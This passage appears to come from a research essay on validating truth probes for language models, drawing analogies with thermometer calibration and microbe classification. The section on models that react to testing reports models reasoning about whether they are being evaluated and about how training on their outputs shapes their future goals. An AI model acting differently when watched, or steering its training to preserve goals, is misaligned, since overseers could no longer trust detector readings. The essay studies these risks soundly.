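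Detection methods would be independent only if their errors had different causes, as the errors in tree-ring and radiocarbon dating do. One step would be to take a probe's labels from formal proofs or program runs instead of from reviewers. Another would be to train a second model on programs and their outputs, leaving out everything people have written about whether code is sound. That model couldn't learn engineers' opinions directly, though it might still learn some of their assumptions from the programs they wrote.

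Researchers can control what a second model learns, which gives them an option that the radiocarbon laboratories lacked. They would still have to use separating questions with known answers to check that its errors differed from the first model's.

### Models that react to testing

Training a model against a detector can make the model more honest or better at evading the detector. A model may also reason about how people are assessing it. OpenAI reports that, by the end of reward-based training focused on capabilities, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about their situation that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were in an alignment evaluation. Even a model that recognises such a test can guess wrongly what the test rewards, so testers cannot assume that it will behave better when watched.

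In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe related reasoning that they noticed in routine tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in test scenarios that did not mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The report does not show a model trying to mislead a detector. But if developers trained on a detector's readings, a model that reasoned this way would have reason to take those readings into account.

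A gas does neither of these things. A cold thermometer cools a small sample slightly, but the effect follows a known law and is the same every time, so the experimenter can correct for it.

Reading a probe disturbs a model even less than that. It leaves the weights unchanged, and as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier prompts. A model can therefore react to testing only through its training or through clues in the text it is reading. Developers can prevent much of the reaction that comes from training by keeping some detectors out of it, though later models may still learn about those detectors from published research. To check for reactions to clues, testers can add or remove hints of a test and see whether the readings change, but this covers only the hints they think of.

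### Carrying a calibration to a new model

Guildner and Edsinger were still finding errors in gas thermometers more than a century after Regnault's experiments. AI developers work on a much shorter timescale. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave is meant to apply up to three months ahead. It also argues that much of a model's behaviour may pass to its successors by default. This would provide some continuity, but two models can behave alike and still represent truth differently.

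The older tests of reliability also assume that the object stays the same. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that repeated measurements should agree only if the system has not changed, and that AI systems can change internally in ways nobody observes directly.

Some new models are built on the same base as old ones. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, a Chinese news article, reports that GLM-5.3 kept the base of GLM-5.2 and gained its new abilities mainly from further training. The role-play study suggests that whether a probe still works after such a change depends on the training. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the truth directions before and after training by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.82 after training on answers in character, 0.40 after the fuller character training,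 and about 0.58 after training on the harmful medical advice.

Suppose true and false statements in the new model differ by an average of three standard deviations along the new direction, and the scatter is normal and equal in every direction. A probe using the new direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. If the old direction has a cosine of 0.40 with the new one, the difference along it would be 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 standard deviations, and the old probe's AUROC would be 0.80. The old probe's threshold may also be wrong.

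In the study, the old probe still detected the rise in readings after the harmful medical advice, at least as strongly as a new one did. But after the fuller character training, the new probe also showed lower readings for modern truths that the character's era had rejected, while the old probe did not. The model's behaviour supported the new probe's result, since the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original.

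Refitting a detector to a new model takes little data. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements for each probe, so a new detector can be ready soon after a new model is. But evidence that the old detector works on superhuman questions does not automatically transfer to the new one. A sealed test can take years, and the model it tested may be out of use by the time the answers are known.

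Comparing the old detector with the new one is also less informative than comparing two thermometers. Regnault could put both thermometers in one bath, but the two detectors read different models, which may hold different things true. If the old detector returns "correct" for the pump software and the new one returns "faulty", the reason may be that the new model found a fault the old model missed. The comparison is clear only for facts that both models certainly know.

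Researchers could test the procedure for building detectors instead of any single detector. They would fix the rules for choosing the labels, layer and threshold, apply them to each new model, and count how often the resulting detector passes validation. New models don't arrive often enough for this to prove much. If the procedure worked on five models out of five, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. This bound holds only if the next model is a random draw from the same population as those five, and it will probably be more capable than any of them.

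AI researchers have advantages that no thermometer maker had. They can keep an exact copy of an old model, run it again on the same text, and change one number in its activations to see how the output changes. *Pluralizing measurement*, a study of how physicists determined the flattening of the Earth, argues that the circularity of measurement is less severe when scientists can better predict and control what they are studying. By that standard, it should be less severe for AI researchers.

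These advantages help most with finding faults in an instrument and testing whether a model uses what a probe reads. Regnault needed years of experiments to vary the details of his thermometers, while a researcher can refit a probe many times in a day. But running one model a million times provides evidence only about that model, and complete access to the activations is not enough to determine whether a direction represents truth or informed opinion.

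### When the reading is a category

The historical instruments mostly gave numbers, whereas a detector's final output is usually a category such as "true" or "false". According to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), metrologists, who study measurement, had not yet agreed whether the word "measurement" should cover categories. A probe produces a score before it assigns a category, but unlike a temperature reading, the score may not have one clear meaning. The *Trilemma* paper points out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the input.

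*From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification* (Papale, 2024) shows that Chang's circle also applies to categories. We cannot directly observe whether an object belongs to a category, so we infer it from the object's similarity to known members. To test the link between similarity and membership, we would need some other way to observe membership. A probe works in the same way, by comparing a new activation vector with those of statements already labelled true.

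Papale's main example is a group of microbes called Methanonatronarchaeia. Two teams started with the same genetic data but put the group in different places on the tree of life. One made it the closest relative of the salt-loving Halobacteria. The other removed the fastest-changing parts of the sequences, which it considered misleading, and placed the group much deeper in the tree. The first team replied that this could also remove useful information. Papale doubts that more data would settle the disagreement, because it is about how to infer ancestry from similarity.

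Papale thinks epistemic iteration still applies to such cases, because each team builds on earlier classifications while changing part of the method. Regnault's comparability also applies, though more weakly, because two faulty detectors can easily agree on a yes-or-no answer. A counterpart to the gas thermometer's shrinking corrections is harder to find, because a verdict either changes or stays the same.

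Researchers could instead count how many verdicts each revision overturns. Papale shows why this is informative with an example from the philosopher Eran Tal. Timekeepers synchronize the world's atomic clocks with regular small corrections. They could apply the same method to human pulses, but the corrections would be hours a month instead of nanoseconds. Atomic clocks need little correction because of how they behave, and timekeepers could not produce that stability by agreement. If few of a detector's verdicts changed from one revision to the next, it would likewise be tracking something stable, though that could be expert opinion.

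Papale rejects Isaac's view that successful measurement reveals features of the world that do not depend on us. Papale calls knowledge objective when it has empirical support and comes from standard procedures that the relevant community accepts. That may be enough for classifying microbes, but whether the pump fails does not depend on which procedures the engineers accept.

Both teams in the microbe dispute fitted their data to a branching tree, although some genes pass sideways between lineages and a network might have described the history better. Because neither team questioned the tree, comparing their results could not reveal this problem. Similarly, comparing several true-or-false probes cannot reveal that the model has no view of the pump software, because none of the probes can return that answer, however they differ in training or layer.
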